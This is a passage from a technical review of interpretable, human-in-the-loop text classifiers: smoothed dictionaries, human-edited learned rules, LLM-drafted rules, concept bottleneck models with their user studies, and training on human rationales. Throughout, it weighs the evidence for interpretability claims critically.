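| A list of months, each followed by "2008" | 1.0000 |
| "the following year, in may, four thousand huguenots assembled" | 0.0052 |
| "may 13 macro madness" | 0.0024 |
| "as you may, or may not have noticed" | 0.0018 |

Jandot and colleagues expect a teacher to set the threshold between 0.0024 and 0.0052. A threshold in that range would exclude the verb, but any value above 0.0024 would also exclude "may 13", which is a real date.

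Smoothing can also match words that nobody put in the dictionary. Given only January, February and March, the model first suggested eight other months, then misspellings, abbreviations, "may" and the German and French names for months.

### Results on health and music pages

The researchers acted as teachers themselves, using pages from a large web directory. They wrote 27 dictionaries for health in 2.4 hours and 24 for music in 1.7 hours, including labelling time. (A later passage in the paper swaps the two counts.) The dictionaries for each topic held fewer than 200 words in total, about seven each.

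They then trained three classifiers per topic on the same 300 pages and tested them on 140,839 others. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random on-topic page higher than a random off-topic one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Features | AUC, health | AUC, music | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.3% | 95.3% | About 7,000 after compression |
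| Plain dictionaries | 86.4% | 94.1% | 24 to 27 |
| Smoothed dictionaries | 95.1% | 96.7% | 24 to 27 |

Accuracy is less informative here. All six classifiers scored between 96.5% and 97.7%, but only about 4% of the test pages belonged to each topic, so a classifier that always answered "no" would have scored 95.7%.

The comparison was slightly unfair to both methods. The researchers mostly chose training pages that the bag-of-words classifier was least sure of, which favoured that classifier, but the dictionaries included knowledge gained from hours of reading other pages. Because each topic had only one teaching session, the experiment also can't show how much the results depend on the teacher.

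### The argument from size and authorship

Jandot and colleagues reason that features made this way are interpretable because there are few of them and the teacher expresses them directly. They didn't test this with readers, and they leave the question open.

The argument from size has some force, since a person can look through 27 weights in a few minutes but not 7,000. According to the paper, the hundred most heavily weighted words in the bag-of-words classifier are easy to interpret, but beyond them the effect of adding or removing a word is very hard to predict. Adding or removing a dictionary should have a more predictable effect, according to the paper. To test this, researchers could show people both classifiers, remove a feature from each, and ask them which pages would change category.

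However, a classifier can be small without people writing it. Jandot and colleagues also forced the bag-of-words classifier to use only as many words as the dictionaries contained, and it performed much worse. This suggests that the teacher's grouping of words made a small classifier more accurate, but the comparison didn't test whether the groups made it easier to understand. Since then, *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) has shown that language models can write complete rule classifiers from data. On text, their rules beat those from a conventional search by large margins.

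Handwritten word lists make a classifier easier to understand mainly for the teacher who wrote them, because she remembers why she wrote each list, while other readers see only the words. Even she doesn't choose the weights, which the algorithm sets. If health pages often mention both hospitals and medicines, the algorithm may divide the weight between those two lists in a way she wouldn't have guessed.

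Smoothing weakens the argument further. With a plain dictionary, a reader can check a match by looking for the word in the list. A smoothed match depends on up to 62 surrounding words and on word counts that nobody wrote or is likely to read. Both versions have the same number of weights, so counting weights doesn't show this difference. The plain dictionary, which is easier to check, was the one that did worse than the bag of words on both topics.

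Smoothing may still help someone who reads only the names of the features. A "months" feature that doesn't count the "May" in "May I help you" fits its name better, so that reader might predict the classifier's output more accurately but find single decisions harder to trace. The teacher could also inspect the ranked contexts and set each threshold herself, but in the experiments a program set them.

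*Enhancing Interpretable Clauses Semantically using Pretrained Word Representation* (Yadav, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) uses a Tsetlin machine, a classifier that learns clauses requiring some words to be present and others absent. Each clause votes for or against a category. People don't write the clauses. To improve accuracy, the method treats a text as if it also contained words similar to its own. In the paper's example, the ten nearest neighbours of "good" include "you" and "way". If the similarity setting is wide enough, a clause that appears to require "you" could match a text that contains "good" but not "you". The paper calls the clauses interpretable, although its experiments use between 1,500 and 3,000 of them, a number its notation defines per category.

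### Rules that a program proposes and people edit

Writing word lists or rules from scratch is slow, and people overlook many ways of expressing the same thing. A program can instead learn candidate rules from labelled text and leave people to accept, reject or edit them. Sen, Danilevsky and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explainable Linguistic Expressions with Neural Inductive Logic Programming for Sentence Classification*, describe a neural network that does the learning. One of their tasks is to find sentences in legal contracts that concern communication between the parties, such as this one:

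*Notices may be transmitted electronically, by registered mail.*

A language-analysis program identifies each action in a sentence and what the action applies to. One learned rule then labels the sentence "communication" if it contains the verb "inform" or "transmit" with "notice" as its object.

A rule of this kind is either true or false, which makes it hard to train by small adjustments. The network therefore begins with blends of conditions. Let *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on be the available conditions, each worth 1 if it holds for an action *a* and 0 if it doesn't. Each slot in a rule computes

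Σ α*ᵢP**ᵢ*(*a*), where the weights α*ᵢ* are at least 0 and add up to 1

The network represents "and" by multiplying the slots and "or" by taking the highest score over all actions and rules. Training shifts the weights within each slot towards the most useful conditions.

In an invented example, a rule has two slots. The first gives a weight of 0.9 to "the verb is *transmit*" and 0.1 to "the tense is future". The second gives 0.8 to "the object is *notice*" and 0.2 to "the tense is future". An action that meets the verb and object conditions but isn't in the future tense scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. After training, the program extracts every combination with a non-zero weight that matches at least one training example. This blended rule could produce four ordinary rules, including one whose only condition is the future tense. For "communication", the program extracted 188 rules.

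*HEIDL* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) presents an interface for editing those rules. It shows how each rule performs on the training data, with up to four sentences that the rule matches correctly and up to four that it matches wrongly. The user can approve or reject the rule, or add and drop conditions and see which sentences the change affects. The finished classifier assigns the label if any approved rule matches, and it has no weights.

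Four IBM data scientists each spent about half an hour on the task and kept between five and eight rules. The training contracts all involved IBM, and Yang and colleagues tested the results on contracts that didn't. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with recall, the share of true cases the classifier finds.

| Classifier | F1 on the test contracts |
|---|---|
| The 188 weighted rules before editing | 0.67 |
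| One person's edited rules (average) | 0.32 |
| Two people's rules pooled (average) | 0.46 |
| Three people's rules pooled (average) | 0.52 |
| All four people's rules pooled | 0.55 |
| The best rules, selected automatically | 0.41 |
| A neural network that reads words in sequence | 0.44 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that editing improves performance on unfamiliar contracts. The pooled rules did outperform the neural network there, but every edited version did worse than the weighted rules the editors started with. The individual classifiers had five to eight rules each and averaged 0.32. Pooling all four sets would give between 20 and 32 rules, less any duplicates.

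Much of the gain from pooling also came from one participant, whose rules, according to the paper, subsumed everyone else's. If this means the others added nothing to the pooled score, that participant reached 0.55 alone. The other three would then have averaged about 0.24 individually and scored 0.43 together, slightly below the neural network. This fits Sen and colleagues' report that three of the four possible groups of three beat the network, since each participant belongs to three of those groups.

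People and programs can divide the work in other ways. *PaTAT* (Gebreegziabher, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a tool for sorting passages by theme, proposes patterns that fit the labels a user has already assigned. In Cody, built by Rietz, Toreini and Maedche, users write and revise the rules themselves while a trained classifier offers further suggestions.

### Editing what a language model drafts

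Language models can now draft the rules and revise them in response to people's comments. In Kovács, Verdha and Recski's *RuleChef* (2026), a language model writes search patterns, tests them on examples it hasn't used for drafting, and revises them. The finished patterns then run without the model.

The researchers tested human feedback on the task of finding personal details in court judgments, which means labelling short stretches of text rather than whole documents. They read the patterns, identified three faulty ones and wrote one sentence of advice about each. The pattern for quantities, for example, matched case numbers such as 1432/03. After the model revised it, F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6 on a scale of 100. The other two categories that received advice gained 3.4 and 0.6 points, and one that received none lost 2.7. Scores varied by about three points between repeated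 runs, so only the improvement in quantities is convincing.

That improvement is decent evidence that someone can find a fault by reading the patterns. But the readers had built the system themselves, and they looked for faults in individual patterns without having to predict what the whole set would do. When the task was to classify 200 bank customers' queries by purpose, the program produced 126 rules that covered 62.5% of the queries with 97.6% precision. The remaining queries would need another classifier, and the rules can't explain its decisions.

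*IDEA* (2026) turns a language model's decision into a set of named factors, each with a numerical weight that people can edit. Experts examined 100 cases that the system had got wrong, set the weights of irrelevant factors to zero and added missing factors. This corrected 38 of the errors. When the researchers gave equivalent written advice to a model that reasons step by step before answering, the model corrected 12. Setting a weight to zero guarantees that the factor no longer counts, whereas a model may not follow written advice. But the sample contained only errors, so the test doesn't show how many correct decisions the same edits would have spoiled.

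Three experts also ranked the factors by importance without seeing the system's weights. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.83 with the system's. This measures how plausible the system's ranking is, not whether the experts could predict its decisions.

### Tests of whether people understood the rules

Sen and colleagues write that their user study confirmed the rules were explainable. In the study, four specialists selected and edited rules, which requires some understanding. In one case, participants removed the future-tense condition from a rule about notices because a sentence about communication can be in any tense. Recall rose by 5% and precision stayed at about 75%. However, the interface showed the effect of each change, so participants could also have found this edit by trial and error. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no objective measure of explainability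 that a program could compute.

*A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019), a companion to *HEIDL* that used the same contracts, reports a more direct check. Before the main task, participants read ten rules and described in plain English what each one did. The paper concludes that the learned rules are explainable. But all six participants were engineers who specialised in writing such rules, so the result may not apply to lawyers or other people who would rely on the classifier. Describing a rule also differs from predicting how a set of rules will classify a new sentence, particularly when several overlap.

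In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 people with no programming experience build filters for YouTube comments in three ways: by labelling examples, writing rules and instructing a language model. Each filter took up to 15 minutes. A rule could remove comments that contained both an insult and a political term, with exceptions for chosen topics. A language model suggested similar phrases to add.

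The researchers asked participants to rate how well they understood their classifier and to explain why it had wrongly removed one comment and wrongly kept another. The explanations are the stronger measure of understanding because they concern actual decisions. But the rule system could show which phrase had triggered a removal, so participants may have needed to do little more than read the screen to explain a wrongly removed comment. To explain a wrongly kept one, they had to work out what their rules lacked.

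Wang, Yurechko and colleagues conclude that rules give users more control and transparency. Participants found rules easiest to start with when they wanted to filter specific topics or events. Written instructions generally produced better filters, mainly because they caught more unwanted comments. However, that comparison used a version of GPT-4 that is now several generations old. People had trouble refining their filters with all three methods, so being able to read a rule didn't necessarily make it easy to improve.

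*Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses a test that would also suit dictionaries and rules. The paper compares ordinary prose with a structured pattern language as ways to describe features inside a language model, each of which responds to certain kinds of text. Twenty-four AI experts read descriptions of 12 features, then wrote phrases they expected to activate each feature and similar phrases they expected not to. The difference in the feature's response to the two sets of phrases showed how well the experts understood which text does and doesn't activate it.

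The patterns generally helped people write phrases that fell on the intended side of the boundary, while the prose descriptions often contained extra details that misled them. But prose did substantially better for two of the features, because the patterns, though accurate, lacked the detail people needed to write phrases that activated those features strongly. In one case, a prose description that mentioned days of the week "indicating specific events" led people to write longer phrases, which activated the feature more strongly.

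## Classifiers that decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model classifies a text in two steps. A neural network predicts which concepts the text contains, and a much simpler calculation turns those predictions into a label. The network can detect a concept such as time pressure even when an email contains no word like "urgent" and only mentions that the office closes at five. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Much of the research on it uses images, but several versions now exist for text.

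### From text to concepts to label

The first part of the model, *g*, reads a text *x* and gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. The second part, *f*, computes the label from those scores:

*c* = *g*(*x*), then *y* = *f*(*c*)

Since *f* receives nothing except the scores, researchers call them a bottleneck. It is usually a linear model with one weight per concept.

Suppose a company builds a fraud filter with two concepts, "time pressure" and "routine business tone". Each counts as 1 if the model detects it and 0 if it doesn't:

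*s* = −0.3 + 1.4 × (time pressure) − 1.6 × (routine business tone)

The logistic function then turns *s* into the probability of fraud, P(fraud).

An email reads "Your mailbox closes at 5 pm today. Confirm your password to keep it." The model detects both concepts, so *s* is −0.3 + 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.5 and the probability of fraud is 0.38. The filter therefore lets the email through. The user agrees about the time pressure but doesn't consider a request for her password routine, so she switches the second concept off. This raises *s* to 1.1 and the probability to 0.75, so the filter now classifies the email as fraud. Researchers call this kind of change an intervention.

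| Time pressure | Routine business tone | *s* | P(fraud) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | Not detected | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Not detected | Not detected | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Detected | Detected | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Not detected | Detected | −1.9 | 0.13 |

As long as each concept is either on or off, these four rows describe *f* completely. Six concepts would need 64 rows, too many to memorise, but a user could still work out any row by hand. She could not do the same for *g*, an ordinary neural network. The table does not show why *g* detected a routine tone in a request for a password, and she would need a post hoc explanation of *g* to investigate that.

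An intervention goes through the model's own calculation, unlike an edit to a LIME explanation, so she sees what the label would have been if the model had judged the concept as she does. But it affects only that one email. The weights don't change, so the filter may well make the same mistake on the next password request. Interventions become human-in-the-loop design, in the sense used here, when a developer collects them and uses them to retrain *g*.

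Developers can train the two parts separately or together. In independent training, *f* learns from concept labels that annotators assigned and never sees the output of *g*. In sequential training, the developer trains *g* first and then trains *f* on the scores it produces, so *f* can compensate for its habits. If *g* often misses time pressure, for example, *f* may learn to rely on that concept less. In joint training, the algorithm adjusts both parts at once to reduce a combined error:

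total error = error in the label + λ × error in the concepts

If the developer sets a small λ, the concept scores can drift from the annotators' labels whenever that makes the final label more accurate.

### Who names the concepts

In the original design, people choose the concepts and label examples of each. For some kinds of text, this design loses little accuracy. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* compares a concept bottleneck model trained on annotated concepts with RoBERTa, a standard neural classifier. The bottleneck model was 66.9% accurate on restaurant reviews (68.2% for RoBERTa), 97.9% on hotel reviews (98.1%) and 88.3% on beer reviews (88.2%).

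However, annotation is expensive, and people may leave out a concept that matters. Text Bottleneck Models, by Ludan and colleagues, therefore use a language model both to propose the concepts and to measure how far each one applies to a text. CB-LLM, by Sun and colleagues, builds a bottleneck into a language model and uses concepts that another language model generated for each class.

People and language models can also share the work. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a fraud classifier from a dataset of emails. Experts had annotated some of the emails, and language models prompted with those annotations had labelled the rest. The researchers chose six of the dataset's features as concepts and renamed them to make them clearer to users.

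Other systems start with no named concepts. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations* introduces ECO-Concept, which learns 20 concepts while it learns to classify. Each concept is a pattern of attention over the words of a text, and the classifier uses only the total attention that each concept receives. To make the concepts readable, one language model is given ten texts in which a concept is strong and describes what they have in common. A second language model uses that description to highlight words in other texts. If the highlights don't match the concept's attention, training adjusts the concept to reduce the difference.

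In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) name the concepts only after training. They attach a small module to each of RoBERTa's 12 layers. Each module produces 56 scores per text, 672 in total, and the label depends only on these scores. Training penalizes the model for using many scores at once and for having scores that duplicate one another. After training, a program collects the phrases that raise each score most, two language models suggest names for the score, and a third chooses between them.

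| Design | Who chooses and names the concepts | What judges whether a text contains them |
|---|---|---|
| Original concept bottleneck model | People | A network trained on people's concept labels |
| Bogani and colleagues' fraud classifier | People, from features in an existing dataset | Small classifiers trained mostly on language models' concept labels |
| Text Bottleneck Models | A language model | A language model |
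| CB-LLM | A language model | A layer built into the classifier |
| ECO-Concept | Training finds them, guided by language models that describe them | Attention learned in training |
| Gated Concept Adapters | Training finds them and language models name them afterwards | Modules learned in training |

### What is lost when nobody chooses or checks the concepts

Ranjbar and colleagues tested whether their classifier uses its 672 scores. Using short comments labelled with 28 emotions, they set the ten scores that most supported a label to zero. The label's probability fell by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.001 when they set ten random scores to zero. For the comment "Lol! But I love your last name though. XD", removing the most supportive scores cut the probability of amusement from 0.87 to 0.11.

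This is good evidence that the scores drive the label, but it doesn't show that their names are right. The drop was even larger, at 0.37, in a version of the model trained without any of the penalties, whose scores were more diffuse and overlapped more. Ranjbar and colleagues warn against reading the drop as a sign that a concept has a clear meaning, and they checked the names separately. In automated audits of 300 named concepts, 100 from each of three tasks, 65% of the names passed under a strict standard and 71% under a looser one. One concept in a news classifier was named "Politics", although the phrases that raised its score included "knee", "points" and "Manchester United".

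A user who switched off the "Politics" concept to stop politics influencing the label would mostly be removing evidence about sport. The output would change, and she would draw the wrong conclusion about why. When annotators define a concept before training, developers can compare its scores with the annotators' labels and count the errors. A concept that an algorithm found has no such labels to check against. An auditor can say that "Politics" is a bad name for it, but not that the model was wrong to detect it in a particular article.

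People who choose the concepts can also require each one to be simpler than the label. Time pressure, for example, is easier to recognise than fraud, so a reader who knows it contributed learns something about the decision. In the emotion classifier, by contrast, one of the leading concepts behind the label "fear" was named "Fear". The name may be accurate, but a user learns little from it about how the classifier recognises fear, because the recognition happens in a part of the model she can't read.

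Developers can steer such a model without reading the concepts' names. Ranjbar and colleagues trained multipliers that turn individual concepts up or down in a classifier of toxic comments. The multipliers nearly halved the average change in the model's raw toxicity score when one identity term replaced another, while F1 for toxicity fell from 0.708 to 0.698. The bottleneck made this control easier, but nobody chose the concepts to turn down or needed to understand the model.

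Having people choose the concepts has drawbacks too. On the emotion task, even letting training find the concepts, the best-known alternative to annotation, reduced the average F1 across emotions from 0.523 for unrestricted RoBERTa to 0.459. A list that people wrote in advance could omit useful evidence. Concepts that no person chose can also make sense to people. In one test of ECO-Concept, participants saw four examples and picked the one that didn't share a concept with the others. They were right between 70% and 90% of the time on seven datasets, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that the groups were coherent, but not that participants could predict how the classifier would use them.

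### Interventions in ordinary language

Users of a standard concept bottleneck model can only change the scores of concepts already on the list. He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-CBM*, remove this limit by using a large language model for the final step. Their experiments classify images, but the language model sees only words, so the same method could work with concepts detected in a text:

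1. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scores the concepts, and a program writes out the names of those it detected.
2. The ordinary model's linear classifier selects the most likely classes as candidates.
3. The language model receives the concept names, the candidates, some solved examples of each and, optionally, a description of each class.
4. It chooses a candidate and writes an analysis of its choice.

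The user can then reply in ordinary language. In one example, the system mistakes a crested auklet, a seabird, for a rhinoceros auklet. The user can correct two concepts by saying that the eye is white and the bill is orange-red. She can also mention a forward-arching feather on the head, which isn't on the list of concepts, or tell the system to compare all the concepts with the examples instead of relying on one or two. Each of these replies leads the system to the right answer.

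With Llama 3, a language model from 2024, this method raised accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs from 75.2% to 81.5%. He and his colleagues argue that it remains as interpretable as a concept bottleneck model because the language model still reasons over named concepts.

The third message is a reason to doubt part of this, because it changes the label without adding a fact about the bird or correcting a concept. The label therefore no longer depends on the concepts alone. A user of the two-concept fraud filter can calculate the effect of an intervention before she makes it. If she uses a language model instead, she has to make the intervention to find out its effect, and the written analysis may not describe how the model reached its answer. She can contribute what she knows much more easily, but she loses the part of the classifier she could have checked by hand.

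### When scores carry more than their names

A concept score can contain information unrelated to the concept's name. Researchers call this leakage. Joint training makes leakage more likely because the algorithm can reduce errors in the predicted label by encoding other useful information in the scores.

Suppose joint training produces a fraud filter with a single concept:

*s* = −7.5 + 10 × (time pressure)

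The network has learned to recognise links to unfamiliar websites, which often appear in fraudulent emails, but no concept on the list covers them. It therefore gives urgent emails with such a link a time-pressure score of 0.9 and other urgent emails a score of 0.6. With 0.9, *s* is 1.5 and the probability of fraud is 0.82. With 0.6, *s* is −1.5 and the probability is 0.18. An interface that shows a concept as detected whenever its score exceeds 0.5 would show only "time pressure" for both emails, so the user would not see that the link determined the label.

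Leakage also makes interventions unreliable. Suppose a user reads an urgent but genuine email and confirms that it puts her under time pressure. The interface changes the time-pressure score from 0.6 to 1, which raises the probability of fraud from 0.18 to 0.92. The classifier now labels the email as fraud, even though her answer about the concept was correct.

Independent training helps because *f* learns from annotators' labels, which are either 0 or 1, so it cannot learn a code hidden in the decimals. This is partly why He and colleagues chose it. A stricter remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before *f* uses it. In their comparison on bird photographs, a "hard" model that does this was 70.8% accurate, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary one. The difference may come partly from leakage and partly from legitimate information about how clearly a concept is present. Leakage also lets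 a model with an incomplete list of concepts stay accurate, and Bogani and colleagues cite a 2026 position paper by Zarlenga that defends leakage.

Even without leakage, graded scores can confuse people who only see whether a concept is on or off. In the two-concept fraud filter, an email with a full score for both concepts has a 0.38 probability of fraud. Lowering the score for routine business tone to 0.6 raises the probability to 0.53. An on-off display would show both concepts as detected both times, but the labels would differ. Bogani and colleagues used this kind of display because intermediate values might be hard to interpret, and they told participants that the same detected concepts could lead to different labels.

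### When the model detects concepts wrongly

A classifier can also fail to detect a concept that is present. On 1,000 test emails, Bogani and colleagues' classifier detected only 7% of the 67 that encouraged the reader to open an attachment and 24% of the 33 that asked for a reply. One likely cause is that such emails were rare in the training data, where only 50 of 1,064 concerned attachments. The classifier still labelled 92.3% of the test emails correctly, because it could rely on more common concepts such as time pressure.

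An interface that shows "attachment interaction" as not detected accurately reports the model's judgement, but is often wrong about the email. LIME can't make this mistake because it only lists words that are in the text. But a user who sees the attachment request in the email will notice the error and learn about a specific weakness in the classifier. How often users notice such errors depends on how clear the concept is. Two of the researchers independently judged which concepts were present in the emails used for their experiment, and they agreed only 74% of the time.

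Renaming the concepts may add to the problem. The concept shown to users as "update notification" was called "curiosity" in the original dataset, and "operational tone" was called "neutral". The new names are easier to understand, but the classifier learned from labels for the old ones. A user who judges "update notification" by the definition on her screen could therefore disagree with the model even when her answer fits that definition and the model's fits the original labels.

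### A test with 363 email readers

Bogani and colleagues used this classifier to test whether concepts help people make decisions. They recruited 401 native English speakers in the UK through an online platform and analysed the results of 363, after excluding those who failed attention checks or repeatedly left the page. Each participant read ten emails, decided whether each was fraudulent or legitimate, and rated their confidence. Participants received no feedback, but the five most accurate people in each group earned a £5 bonus.

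The researchers removed the senders' addresses so that participants couldn't rely on evidence missing from the concepts. They also arranged for the model to be right on eight of each person's ten emails, so a participant who always accepted its label would score 80%.

| Group | Participants | Help provided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 89 | None | 76% |
| Label only | 95 | The model's label | 81% |
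| Concepts shown | 92 | The label and six boxes showing which concepts the model detected | 83% |
| Concepts editable | 87 | The same boxes, which participants could switch on or off to update the label | 83% |

All three supported groups did significantly better than participants working unaided. The three groups did not differ significantly from one another, so the model's label alone could account for most of the benefit.

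The concepts seemed more useful when the model was wrong. On emails it mislabeled, participants who saw the concepts were 68% accurate, against 55% for those who saw only the label (p = .047). The concepts may give people a reason to doubt a wrong label, for example by showing that the model has missed an obvious threat. But this evidence is tentative, because the result was only just significant at the .05 level and each participant saw just two such emails. In addition, the group with editable concepts saw the same boxes and did not do significantly better than the label-only group on these emails.

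Participants who could edit the concepts made an average of 6.9 interventions over the ten emails. They changed 22% of the concepts that the model had wrong, judged by the dataset's annotations, and 9% of those it had right, so they left most of the errors alone. Thirty-one of the 87 participants never changed anything.

Participants were right on 82% of the emails where they intervened and 83% of those where they didn't, a difference that was not significant. This comparison can't settle whether intervening helps, because people may intervene more on difficult emails. However, excluding the participants who never intervened didn't change the overall conclusion.

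One reason may be that even a user who corrected every concept to match the annotations would have improved few labels overall. When the researchers gave *f* the annotated concepts instead of the detected ones, its accuracy on the 1,000 test emails was 93%, barely higher than the full model's 92.3%. For many of the remaining errors, the problem was probably that the six concepts didn't contain enough information, or that *f* weighed them badly.

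Seeing or editing concepts had no significant effect on confidence or on overall trust in the system. Trust differed on only one of eight questions, and only after the researchers excluded participants who never edited. Those who did edit gave a median rating of 3.5 out of 7 to the statement that the system could outperform a novice, compared with 4 in the label-only group. People who chose to edit may have been more sceptical from the start, or they may have seen more of the model's mistakes, in which case slightly lower trust would be reasonable.

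### When editing concepts paid off

Bogani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 342 participants who had to tell two species of sparrow apart in photographs. The task was unfamiliar to most people, but the concepts, such as a striped chest, were easier to check. Participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. They were right on 88% of the photographs where they intervened and 79% of the others.

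The group with editable concepts was 83% accurate and the label-only group 79%, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers excluded participants who never edited, the editable-concepts group's accuracy rose to 86% and the difference became significant (p = .049). They conclude that interaction helps when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and use the controls.

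Excluding people who ignored the controls may also leave the more diligent participants, while the label-only group keeps its less diligent ones. Bogani and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion had no comparable effect in the email study. But their estimates differ less between the two studies than this suggests. The exclusion raised the odds of a correct answer with editable concepts, relative to working unaided, from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 for birds, increases of about a quarter and a third. Diligence could therefore explain a good part of the benefit.

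Correcting the bird concepts could also improve accuracy more. With correct concepts, *f* identified all 59 test photographs, while the full model was 81.4% accurate, so its mistakes came from *g*, the part that users could correct. A developer can make the same comparison before building an interface for interventions. If correct concepts would hardly improve the labels, asking users to supply them is unlikely to help.

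### Good decisions and understanding

Decision accuracy doesn't measure understanding directly. A participant who always accepted the email classifier's label without looking at the concepts would have scored 80%, only three points below the groups that saw them. Another participant might understand the classifier well but misjudge an email because she knows little about fraud. A simulation test, such as asking participants before each click on a box whether the label would change, would have come closer to measuring understanding. Even attentive participants might have found such questions difficult, because they knew which label each concept counted towards but not the weights or the graded scores.

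ECO-Concept's developers did ask people to predict a model's output, in the forward test described earlier. Despite its weaknesses, the test allows a comparison with post hoc explanation under the same conditions. On beer reviews, participants predicted the output correctly 98% of the time with ECO-Concept's explanations, 97% with those from COCKATIEL, a method that extracts concepts from a finished classifier, and 81% without explanations. On news articles the figures were 87%, 83% and 71%. These percentages are consistent with 60 answers for each method, in which case ECO-Concept and COCKATIEL would differ by one answer on the beer reviews and two on the news articles.

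## Training on the passages people mark as reasons

Rationales, the passages annotators mark as reasons for a label, give a learning algorithm information about why the label is right. A neural network trained on them is about as opaque as one trained without them, so its users still depend on highlights to see why it chose a label. Supporters of the method expect these highlights to be better because the network has learned to rely on the words a person would rely on.

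Annotators usually mark each text once, before training, and never see how their marks affected the model. This makes rationale training a borderline case of human-in-the-loop design, although a developer can repeat the training whenever people review the classifier's output.

### How the marks enter training

The simplest method turns each marked passage into an extra training example. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this with cancer pathology reports in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*. If a specialist had marked the words showing that a tumour was in the breast, those words became a second, very short document labelled "breast". Removing the irrelevant text should make it easier to train the algorithm to connect the words with the label.

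Another method is to train a network's attention weights, or similar weights for whole sentences, to favour passages like those people marked.

Developers can also add a second term to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

L = *w*₁ L_label + *w*₂ L_rationale

L_label is the usual penalty for wrong labels. For a single text it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label, so it is zero when the model is right and completely certain. L_rationale penalizes the model for departing from the human marks, and often measures how far its attention weights are from them. If the developer sets *w*₂ to zero, the marks have no effect, and if she sets it high, the model may lose some accuracy to match them.

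### Which highlights people prefer

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, tested whether people prefer the highlights of a network trained on human rationales. They used 2,000 film reviews averaging 32 sentences each. In 1,800 of the reviews, annotators had marked about eight sentences each as their reasons. The researchers trained on these reviews and tested on the other 200.

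The researchers compared two nearly identical networks. Each turned every sentence into a list of numbers and added up the lists, giving some sentences more weight than others. One network learned from the rationales to estimate the probability that an annotator would mark a sentence, and used that probability as the sentence's weight. The other learned its weights from the labels alone. To explain a decision, they highlighted the three sentences with the greatest weight.

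The rationale-trained network classified 90.0% of the test reviews correctly and the label-trained network 88.5%, a difference of three reviews. Both networks classified 166 of the reviews correctly. For each of these, crowd workers saw the label and two copies of the review, one with each network's highlights. They chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label or called the two equal. Strout and colleagues discarded the answers of workers who failed a test question and required at least two of the remaining workers to agree. They then compared the label-trained network's highlights with three sentences picked at random.

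| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rationales vs trained on labels only | 43% | 20% | 36% |
| Trained on labels only vs random sentences | 57% | 16% | 27% |

The judges preferred the rationale-trained highlights about twice as often as the others. With 166 reviews, a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. But the highlights all came from one pair of trained networks, each the best of several runs, so another pair might show a larger or smaller gap. The random sentences were a weak baseline, yet they matched or beat the label-trained network's highlights on 43% of the reviews. In a typical review, an annotator would have marked about a quarter of the sentences, so three random ones will often include a good reason.

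For example, in one favourable review, the label-trained network gave the most weight to a sentence about the constraints of New York society, which describes the plot. The rationale-trained network gave the most weight to "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", which is a reason to call the review positive.

The researchers showed the judges a label and asked which highlights best supported it, so the test measured plausibility. The highlights have some connection to the network's decision because the sentence weights are part of its computation. However, a weight shows how much of a sentence enters the sum, not whether the sentence pushed the result towards "positive" or "negative". The researchers also did not ask the judges to predict how either network would classify a new review.

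Strout and colleagues also looked at the reviews that both networks got wrong, of which the reported accuracies imply there were only nine. On these, the rationale-trained network tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong label, while more of the other network's highlights supported the correct label. The researchers call this analysis too small to be conclusive, but the pattern would be a problem in practice, because a user who sees three good reasons for a wrong label is less likely to question it than one who sees highlights that don't fit the label. The rationale-trained network's highlights may even be the more faithful ones, if those sentences did cause the error.

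### Annotators who differ in reliability

Strout and colleagues treated every mark as equally good in training, but crowd workers vary in how carefully they mark passages. Arous and colleagues' system MARTA, which Wu and colleagues' survey lists under interpretability, gives more influence to workers it estimates to be reliable. A worker who marked the first sentence of every document, regardless of content, should therefore have little effect on the classifier.

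*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) groups MARTA with Strout and colleagues' network as systems that pick out reasons while computing the label and learn to do so from human marks. The case that MARTA gives better explanations therefore rests on the passages it picks out. Reducing the influence of careless workers should bring these passages closer to the reasons a careful person would give, and so make them more plausible, but that would not show that the classifier relies on them more.

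### The argument over attention weights

These systems explain a decision by showing which parts of the text the network weighted most heavily. Researchers disagree about whether these attention weights are explanations at all. According to Strout and colleagues, Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that the weights don't correlate well with gradient-based scores, which Jain and Wallace considered more faithful to the model's reasoning. Strout and colleagues reply that attention still gives some insight into at least one point inside the network and affects what the later parts learn. DeYoung and colleagues found that attention's comprehensiveness score on film reviews fell between those of LIME and random scores, which supports neither side completely.

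Training attention on human marks adds a new difficulty, because a network's attention can change without changing its prediction. In the invented Spielberg classifier, the word weights for "Spielberg directs a dull but lavish film" add up to 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62 for "positive". Suppose a network does the same calculation in two layers. The lower layer computes the sum and copies it to all seven word positions. The upper layer averages the seven positions, weighting them by attention. Every position contains 0.5, so the average is 0.5 however the network distributes its attention.

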